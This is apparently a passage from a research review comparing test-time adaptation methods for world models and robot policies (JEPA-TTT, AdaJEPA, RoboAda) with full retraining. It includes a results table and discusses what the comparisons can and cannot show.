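These two abilities can fail separately. A KeyChest player might write down that the blue key opens the near chest and then try every other key first. Another might keep no notes and succeed by trying everything. The second player would score better on final success if extra attempts carried no penalty, while the first would score better on a check of the notes. An experimenter could tell the two failures apart by giving the agent correct notes. If it still searches everywhere, the fault lies in how it uses them.

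World models have a similar problem. AdaJEPA can predict its own moves well and still plan badly, because its model is wrong about moves it hasn't tried. Optimism might help AdaJEPA by leading it to try something new, but it could simply prolong the search in ScrambleToolBench, where the agent already had the relevant information.

### How close adaptation comes to full retraining

The most direct comparison is in the JEPA-TTT experiments. For each of the eight changes, Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained a new world model from scratch on 3,000 episodes from the changed environment. The table averages the two changes in each task.

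| Task | Frozen model | JEPA-TTT, up to 500 episodes | New model, 3,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Crossing two rooms | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Moving a robot hand to a cube | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

With a sixth of the new episodes, JEPA-TTT nearly matched the retrained model in three of the four tasks. In the arm-reaching task, the saving was even larger, about 25,000 steps compared with up to 600,000, but the gap in the final score was also larger. This gap doesn't seem inherent to small updates, because a variant that trained on smaller batches, taken only from the current episode, averaged about 0.93 on the same two changes.

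The new models had more data, and they also had the advantage of learning to estimate the task score from labels collected in the changed environment. But most of their data came from random or roughly guided actions, whereas JEPA-TTT learned from its own attempts at the task. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much either method gained from its training data rather than from its way of learning.

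In AdaJEPA's tests on block shapes seen in training, a model trained on 1,000 recorded trajectories reached 61% when it adapted during use, while a frozen model trained on 64,000 reached 54%. Adaptation made up for a great deal of missing data here, but more data still helped the adaptive model. The frozen model had not been retrained on a changed environment, so these results don't show final performance after retraining.

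Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared RoboAda with a version of the policy π0 that other researchers had retrained to withstand disturbances. Across five kinds of disturbance to the robot's commands, the original policy succeeded 45.0% of the time, the retrained one 53.3% and the original with RoboAda 65.8%. After a single sudden push, the retrained policy succeeded more often than the original with RoboAda (40.8% against 34.8%), because a push ends before RoboAda can learn much from it. The other researchers had retrained the policy before the disturbances, not in response to a particular change.

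None of these experiments compared the adaptive method with full retraining on the same small amount of new data. To test this for JEPA-TTT, researchers could take the same pretrained model, update all its parameters on the same 500 episodes and compare the two methods' scores throughout.
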